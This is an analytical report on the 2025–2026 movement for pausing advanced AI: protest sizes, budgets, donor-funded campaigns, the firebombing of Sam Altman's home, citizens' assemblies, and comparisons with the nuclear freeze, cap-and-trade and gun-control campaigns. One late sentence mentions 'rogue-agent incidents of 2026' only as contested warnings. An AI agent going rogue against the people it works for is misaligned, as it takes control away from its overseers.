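Crowd counts vary by outlet. For the July march, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* gives a little over 200. For November, ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) gives roughly 1,000, but Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gives only "hundreds". The San Francisco marchers demanded only that the head of each major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others do.

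*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 300 marchers in February would have become about 730 by late November, so a turnout of 1,000 would be ahead of the trend. But the trend is based on a handful of marches, and the latest one followed months of alarming news about AI. The group also imagines a march of a million people in Westminster, which would take ten doublings from 1,000, or almost six years at the reported pace. It doesn't expect to get there by steady growth alone, since in its scenario an AI disaster brings out the crowd.

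Budgets are small too. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and mid-2026, while working in more than 15 countries. It warned that its funds would run out in October. Its British chapter costs about £100,000 a year.

PauseAI US, a separate American organization, says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and generated over 5,000 calls and emails. If all those calls and emails had gone to Congress, each office would have received about nine. The United States does have a mass movement about AI, but it is mostly about where data centers are built. The Facebook groups opposing them have more than 525,000 members.

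Even within this small movement, one group's conduct has affected another's reputation. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026) reproduces an email in which PauseAI broke with the American group's leadership, saying it criticizes harmful actions but does not attack people's character. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has argued that working for the AI companies is wrong and that there is no polite way to say so. Some commenters defended her, saying that moral condemnation makes milder criticism easier to voice. Others said they had disliked PauseAI, or hesitated to join it, because of the American group. If people who follow AI safety this closely confused the two organizations, a congressional aide could easily confuse either one with a think tank.

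### A coalition with a wealthy host

The Future of Life Institute has tried to win public support through organizations that already have a following. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates. Their political variety helps against the charge of partisanship, but because they were famous, the list does less against the charge of elitism.

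*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the institute's next effort, a gathering of about 90 union officials, church leaders, progressives and Trump supporters at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. None of them knew who else was coming. The institute invited nobody from the industry because its staff had seen corporate interests take over such events. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March, whose principles include keeping humans in control of AI and protecting children. At least 94 percent of those present approved each position. The American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America all signed the declaration.

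Those endorsements matter more than celebrities' signatures. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, helped draft the declaration and has to answer to her members for what she signs. She told Nguyen that lawmakers could ignore one union's request on child safety but would be nervous if several unions and churches asked together. The declaration is also some evidence against Leicht's prediction of drift, since human control of AI remained a central demand even though the participants had other priorities. But the institute chose the guests and kept the list private, and agreeing on principles is much easier than agreeing on what to give up for them.

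To show that the public agreed, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters, and every principle won at least 69 percent support (*New Poll*, 2026). Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the results depend on how attractive the institute made the alternatives, as they do in the AI Policy Institute's polls.

The institute is also advertising. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced "Protect What's Human" in February, with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The ads praise human hands and honest work, and barely resemble a warning about extinction. As a charity, the institute can't use them to support candidates. The budget is about 13 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports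 that the institute is also PauseAI's largest single funder.

None of this is strictly astroturfing, because the institute put its name and a budget on the campaign. Still, the institute says on its website that it is "building a pro-human movement", but Joe Allen of Humans First, one of its guests in New Orleans, said, "No one is going to engineer a pro-human movement ..." Humans First itself grew out of a donor-funded project.

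### Can donors pay for public engagement?

The line is harder to draw when donors pay people whom audiences already trust. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 on the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for about a dozen online creators who had made videos on subjects such as romance novels and climate change. During the program, 60 percent of their content had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 content projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend as much in six months as PauseAI had spent in three years.

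ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got far more views by paying creators than from its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored on Hank Green's science channel drew 1.8 million. Those viewers had come to watch a creator they liked, so the views measure how many people ControlAI can pay to reach and are weak evidence of how many support it.

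Green took ControlAI's sponsorship but told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the money evidently didn't buy his opinion. But viewers could have wrongly assumed that he shared ControlAI's fears, and labeling the video as sponsored wouldn't necessarily have corrected that mistake.

Adequate disclosure would therefore have to cover more than a single video. A creator who receives a fellowship and starts posting mostly about AI appears to have developed a new interest. Followers would need to know about the fellowship, the 60 percent rule, who pays for the program and whether the funder can approve or reject content. The last item matters most because a grant with no conditions leaves the creator free to conclude that the funder is wrong.

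Even complete disclosure would only make the process fairer, which in Schmidt's terms improves throughput. It wouldn't show that anyone had asked for the policies. Donors can legitimately pay for a meeting hall, a training course or a video that tells people about a risk. But a movement's claim to represent the public has to rest on what people then do without being paid, such as joining, paying dues, choosing leaders and sometimes overruling the donor. PauseAI's French chapter has more than a hundred paying members, who are better evidence of public support than a million sponsored views, though there are very few of them.

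Following Leicht's advice to avoid movement-building probably wouldn't have prevented the accusation of astroturfing. David Sacks was already making it in November 2025, before the New Orleans meeting and the $8 million campaign, although paying influencers gave his side a better example of it.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at the company's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in and threatened to burn the building down. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.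 According to Transformer, the two had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with two protest groups. He posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including one in December 2025 in which he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Stop AI, a smaller group that blocks and pickets AI companies, said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after he was told that it would.

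Both groups immediately condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls such violence contrary to the group's aims and, "more to the point", morally wrong. Stop AI had faced a similar crisis in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over alleged threats from Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Stop AI denounced him and said it had itself warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI's rules against lawbreaking predate both incidents. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience.

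Critics blamed the groups' message rather than their rules. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also blamed "doomer" rhetoric. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to hold peaceful groups responsible and warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed extremism. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do".

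Moreno-Gama had found two nonviolent groups before the attack, so his case doesn't help Sizemore's argument much. But one failure can't refute it, because nobody can count the people whom organizing has steered away from violence. The case is weak evidence for Weiss-Blatt's argument too, since very large numbers of people have heard that AI might kill everyone and almost none of them have attacked anybody.

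No published survey seems to have measured what the attack did to AI safety's reputation. Many social media users cheered or joked about the firebombing, but they aren't a representative sample of the public. Two polls cover the periods before and after the attack. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm from AI hardly moved between March and September, and the adults whom Annenberg interviewed both before and after April barely changed their views. The attack therefore had no large, lasting effect on opinion of AI, but neither poll measured opinion of the people who warn about it.

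Any damage in Washington was short-lived. An online account in Moreno-Gama's name had discussed Soares's book, but by September members of Congress were coming to hear from Soares.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Pull the Plug, the group that marched with PauseAI in February, wants ordinary people to decide how AI develops. Its founders, Harry Atkinson and the Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken, call for citizens' assemblies with legal force. Organizers of such an assembly choose members by lottery to resemble the population. The members question experts from different sides and try to agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but organizers survey the participants before and after their discussions instead of asking them to agree on recommendations.

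Either method would avoid several of the problems that worry Leicht. Participants have time to learn the details, so they can consider policies too complicated for a protest slogan. Organizers can convene a new group when the technology changes, without asking a movement to abandon its founding demand. A lottery picks the participants, so donors can't choose people who already agree with them.

An assembly needs to choose its members by lottery so that they aren't self-selected. February's march ended with what its organizers called an assembly, in which people discussed their fears in small groups. PauseAI says that marchers who had come because of AI's present harms ended up supporting a pause, but everyone there had just chosen to march alongside PauseAI. Kestin and Soares's audience at Harvard was also self-selected.

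The small size of an assembly is also a problem. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a random sample of 100 people and about 3 for a sample of 1,000, so a 55 to 45 vote among 100 people wouldn't show what a majority of the country would conclude after hearing the same evidence. People who accept an invitation to spend several weekends discussing AI may also differ from those who decline. A larger deliberative poll reduces the margin of error, but each participant gets less time with the experts.

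An assembly funded by Moskovitz or by OpenAI would also be suspected of serving its funder, especially if the funder chose the speakers. Public money would help, as would letting AI companies, safety researchers and critics of both approve the briefing materials.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that climate and economic campaigners have demanded citizens' assemblies for years with little success, and argues that AI assemblies are unlikely to gain much influence where even basic regulation is missing. Congress is unlikely to hand its lawmaking power to people chosen by lottery. An assembly also creates no bloc of voters that could unseat a politician, so it can make a policy more legitimate without making it more salient.

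A state could start more modestly. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom sought advice from academics. He could have put the same questions to a few hundred Californians chosen by lottery, with the academics there to answer the group's own questions.

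## What do earlier causes with wealthy or expert backers show?

Having rich donors and expert leaders has not doomed earlier American causes to failure. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, the climate bill of 2009–10 and the gun control movement after 2012 all had elite backing. The freeze and gun control campaigns also had volunteers in local chapters, so they could show politicians that they had real public support, and both survived serious defeats. The climate bill had more money than either but no comparable membership, and it failed in the Senate. Scholars still disagree about how much the volunteers achieved, and all three cases differ from AI in important ways.

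### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign began with an expert, the defense researcher Randall Forsberg. In December 1979, she told a meeting of peace activists to change their main demand, which was that only the United States stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She argued that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which four organizations published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

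Forsberg planned to win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then the wider public before bringing the issue into elections. Activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait, and collected more than 12,000 signatures to put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan carried, even though he wanted a large nuclear buildup. Like the Republicans who opposed data centers in 2026, these voters supported a cause without letting it decide their choice of candidate.

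Other places copied the method. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. That June, a rally in New York drew nearly a million people by Wittner's account, or about 750,000 according to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*. In the autumn, the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Together with the cities and counties that also voted, those states made up about a third of the national electorate. Support averaged about 72 percent in polls from 1982 and 1983.

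The freeze campaign had wealthy patrons too. The Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller funds spent about $7 million building up antinuclear groups between 1974 and 1982, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*, an unsympathetic account. But the freeze's national office attracted large donors only after the local campaign had taken off. At its peak, the office had 25 paid staff and an annual budget of $1.3 million in 1984 dollars, while the campaign had 1,800 chapters and between 45,000 and 72,000 volunteers. These estimates come from *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman 1994), by a sociologist who had been active in the campaign.

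Opponents still called the nuclear freeze campaign fake. In *Freeze Campaign Is Flim-Flam, Not Grassroots*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly described a "Monday Group" of 20 organizations that met weekly in Washington and assigned lobbyists to each member of Congress. She took this as proof that the campaign was a professional operation. Reagan went further and told reporters in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, but an FBI report found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement.

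Schlafly may well have been right about the lobbying, but a campaign can have both professional lobbyists in Washington and thousands of real volunteers elsewhere. Reagan's staff seem to have understood this. In an April 1982 memo that Maar found in the Reagan archives, White House aide Red Cavaney warned of "the grassroots strength of the nuclear freeze issue" and advised against deriding its supporters. Officials had little reason to exaggerate an opponent's strength to one another, so their private memos are better evidence than either side's public claims.

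### Did the freeze change Reagan's policy?

No freeze took effect. The House passed a nonbinding resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected a similar one, and Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a party that had put the freeze in its platform. Press coverage and large donations then declined, and in 1987 the national organization merged with an older antinuclear group.

Wittner nevertheless considers the campaign a success. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Large reductions followed after Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union.

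Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's book *Dreams for a Decade*, argues that such accounts give activists too much credit. Reagan's negotiators rejected the freeze and pursued the "zero option", which would eliminate both sides' ground-based intermediate-range missiles. The administration also placed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe, against the movement's demands, and later traded them for the Soviet ones. In Griffith's view, the December 1987 treaty served American strategy by removing missiles that threatened Western forces.

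By 1987 the American movement had faded, so pressure at home can't have been the immediate reason for the treaty. Wittner can answer that the movement also worked through Gorbachev, who met its leaders and said his thinking had absorbed antiwar groups' demands. Gorbachev had reasons to flatter Western opinion, but he also followed activists' advice by halting Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same.

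The case is stronger for Reagan's change of language, which came while the movement was growing. But that change was partly a tactic. The White House aide James Cicconi argued that the administration had to adopt the movement's "freeze language" to co-opt any significant part of it. Maar thinks the campaign lost much of its momentum because Reagan proposed a missile defense system in 1983, and because politicians won votes by praising the freeze and then compromised on the resolution.

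A more concrete result came in December 1982, a month after the referendums, when Congress delayed funding for the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze movement for the delay and say no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons program. However, Congress did not cancel the missile.

### The climate bill of 2009–10

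Climate campaigners took almost the opposite approach. They wanted a cap-and-trade law, which would limit total carbon emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. A similar system had cut the pollution that causes acid rain at a lower cost than expected. In 2007, the heads of several large environmental groups and more than two dozen companies launched the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to write a bill together. Each member paid $100,000 a year. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) describes how the environmentalists expected the companies to bring Republican votes.

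Major foundations also committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to climate work, some of it outside the United States. In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Conservative Tea Party activists confronted members of Congress at town halls that summer, and opponents' ads claimed the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year in higher energy prices. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing a bill because no version could get 60 votes.

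The best-known explanation, *Naming the Problem* by the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), compares the bill with the health care law that President Obama signed in March 2010. Health reformers bargained with industry too, but they also had Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations. HCAN linked existing local groups across dozens of states and had them agree on detailed principles before the fight began. It raised $47 million, including $27 million from one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies.

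The difference showed when each bill ran into trouble. In January 2010, the Democrats lost their 60th Senate vote when a Republican won a seat in Massachusetts. HCAN dropped its top priority, a public insurance plan, but its local groups kept pressing wavering Democrats to pass the rest of the bill. That April, an explosion on a BP oil rig upset the drilling compromises that climate negotiators had been offering oil-state senators. The negotiators had no similar network to keep the pressure on.

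Climate campaigners did spend money on reaching the public. One group, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million on advertising, more than HCAN's entire budget, and reportedly had 200 organizers in 28 states. But Skocpol argues that it asked people only to support the general idea of climate action, while insiders settled the details. In May 2009, just 24 percent of Americans said in one poll that they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

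She also thinks USCAP's bargaining was lopsided. A company could win favorable terms within the partnership while its trade association fought the bill. The environmental groups depended entirely on reaching a deal, so they kept making concessions.

### What Skocpol's critics answered

Leaders of two environmental groups in USCAP blamed Obama for putting health reform first, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and Trade Post Mortems Overlook Fatal Flaw of Hide the Price* (2013). The center itself thought the bill's mistake was hiding its carbon price. Others blamed the recession. In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, the writer agreed with much of Skocpol's analysis but pointed out that hardly anyone had foreseen the Tea Party, so the environmental groups were no more naive than the rest of Washington.

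Bill McKibben, a climate activist who favors mass organizing, questions the comparison with health reform in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He argues that a weak health law still helps people, while a weak climate law may do too little before time runs out, so passing a bill is not enough.

Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that she had not set out to blame environmentalists, and that she had identified Republican extremism as the main obstacle in her report. That makes it harder to say what a grassroots network would have changed. She also concedes in the report that cap-and-trade's failure was unsurprising, given the Senate's 60-vote rule and the opposition of Democrats from coal and oil states. Health reformers avoided that rule by passing their final changes under a procedure that needs only a simple majority.

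A climate version of HCAN might have kept some Democrats from giving up, but it probably couldn't have won over Republicans who feared their own activists. Senate insiders Skocpol interviewed also dismissed HCAN's importance, though they may have missed what it did in House districts. Her evidence best supports the limited claim that local members can stop allies from abandoning a bill when it becomes politically damaging to support.

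### Gun control after 2012

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Shannon Watts, a mother of five in Indiana, responded by starting Moms Demand Action. The following spring, a minority of senators blocked wider background checks on gun buyers, although almost everyone polled supported them.

Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, already had a coalition of more than 1,000 mayors. In 2014 it merged with Watts's group, Moms Demand Action, which said it had 130,000 mothers and chapters in all 50 states. Bloomberg pledged $50 million to the combined organization, Everytown for Gun Safety. Moms Demand Action kept its own identity, according to Everytown's *Mayors Against Illegal Guns and Moms Demand Action to Join Forces* (2014).

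The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm immediately attacked the new group's elite backing. In *Bloomberg Rebrands Gun Control Apparatus, Pledges $50 Million to Fight NRA* (2014), it called the group Bloomberg's latest attempt "to buy your rights" and mocked the idea that a network one man had created could be grassroots. This was unfair to Watts's volunteers, who had organized before the merger, but the movement did depend heavily on one donor. By 2022, Bloomberg had reportedly given more than $270 million to gun control causes and candidates, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Michael Bloomberg and the Gun-Violence Prevention Movement* (2022) called him arguably the movement's most dominant figure.

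With Congress deadlocked, Everytown turned to state legislatures, companies and voters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bloomberg's new $50 million gun safety push, one mom at a time* quotes Bloomberg's advice to wear legislators down with "one mom and another mom". He also said, on the day Everytown launched, that at least 16 states had strengthened background checks. The new organization can't have brought about those laws, though the older groups may have helped.

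Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It was the first major federal gun control law in almost 30 years. The law tightened checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money for programs such as "red flag" laws, which let courts temporarily take guns from dangerous people. It did not require background checks for all private sales.

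In 2022 Congress passed a federal gun law in response to a school massacre, which it had failed to do in 2013. Everytown's volunteers, whose movement grew between those years, may have made it easier for senators to vote yes. But the NRA had also weakened, after a lawsuit by New York's attorney general and a failed attempt at bankruptcy, and the 2022 bill required less of gun owners than the 2013 one, so the sequence of events doesn't show how much the volunteers mattered.

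### What helps a cause survive an elite image

Having many chapters doesn't guarantee that a movement will outlast its national office. Kleidman also studied the Emergency Peace Campaign, which wealthy Quaker families funded in 1936 and 1937 to keep the United States neutral. It had almost as many chapters as the freeze, but most consisted of one or two people carrying out programs the national office had planned. When that office closed, so did every chapter. Many freeze chapters, by contrast, survived their national office's decline, and some grew.

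| Campaign | Main backers | Organized public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Peace Campaign, 1936–37 | Quaker families | Almost 1,700 chapters, mostly one or two people | Closed within two years |
| Nuclear freeze, 1979–86 | Peace groups, then foundations | 1,800 largely independent chapters | No freeze; debated effect on arms policy |
| Climate bill, 2009–10 | Foundations, companies and environmental groups | Mostly advertising and paid organizers | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
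| Health reform (HCAN), 2008–10 | Atlantic Philanthropies, unions | Existing local groups in dozens of states | Passed without the public insurance plan |
| Everytown, from 2014 | Bloomberg | Volunteer chapters in all 50 states | Partial federal law in 2022 |

The freeze chapters probably lasted because their members ran them. Members chose their own campaigns, trained local leaders, and eventually won control of the national organization from the peace groups that had founded it. That control also helps counter the charge of astroturfing.

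Dues matter more for a movement's survival than for its growth. The freeze required none, which made joining easy, but its national office then depended on outside donors who left after 1984. Covering its peak budget would have taken about $720 a year from each chapter, or between $18 and $29 from each volunteer:

$1,300,000 ÷ 1,800 chapters ≈ $720 per chapter

Some chapters couldn't or wouldn't contribute, so the office might never have collected the full amount, but even part of it would have made the fall less severe. HCAN raised about a fifth of its money from its member organizations and more than half from Atlantic Philanthropies, so dues can give members a stake even when a wealthy donor provides most of the money.

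Everytown shows that a cause can last for years on one man's fortune if it also has real volunteers, though this is riskier because the donor could lose interest. Elite money can also change what a movement asks for. Kleidman notes that several writers blamed the freeze's sponsors, some of whom were close to the Democratic Party, for steering it toward milder demands and conventional politics. But he also found that outside money paid for training and organizers, which brought in more volunteers.

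### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe comparable to those behind the nuclear freeze and gun control campaigns. By 1982, nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities. Gun control advocates could point to particular schools and name the children killed there. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 are warnings that people can interpret in different ways. The freeze campaign shows that people will organize against a disaster that hasn't happened yet, but they already knew what the weapon could do. Sandy Hook shows that even a visible disaster may not be enough to get a law through the Senate.

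Ordinary people could support the freeze without giving up anything they used. AI is more like fossil fuels, because people rely on it at work and at home. Rules on the most powerful future models would not affect today's chatbots, but the industry can still warn of higher prices or lost conveniences, much as opponents of the climate bill warned of a $3,100 energy bill.

McKibben's objection also applies to AI. If preventing a catastrophe requires strict limits before companies build a dangerous system, a modest first law may not delay them long enough to pass a stronger one. Gun control advocates, by contrast, could accept a partial law in 2022 knowing that it might save some lives and that they could seek stronger laws later.

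The companies' role is the largest difference from the gun and nuclear cases. Bloomberg made his fortune in financial data and did not sell guns. In AI, both sides have industry money, and Anthropic sells the technology it wants the government to regulate. The closest parallel is USCAP, whose environmentalists also hoped that industry support would persuade skeptical Republicans. In the end, no Republican senator backed the bill.
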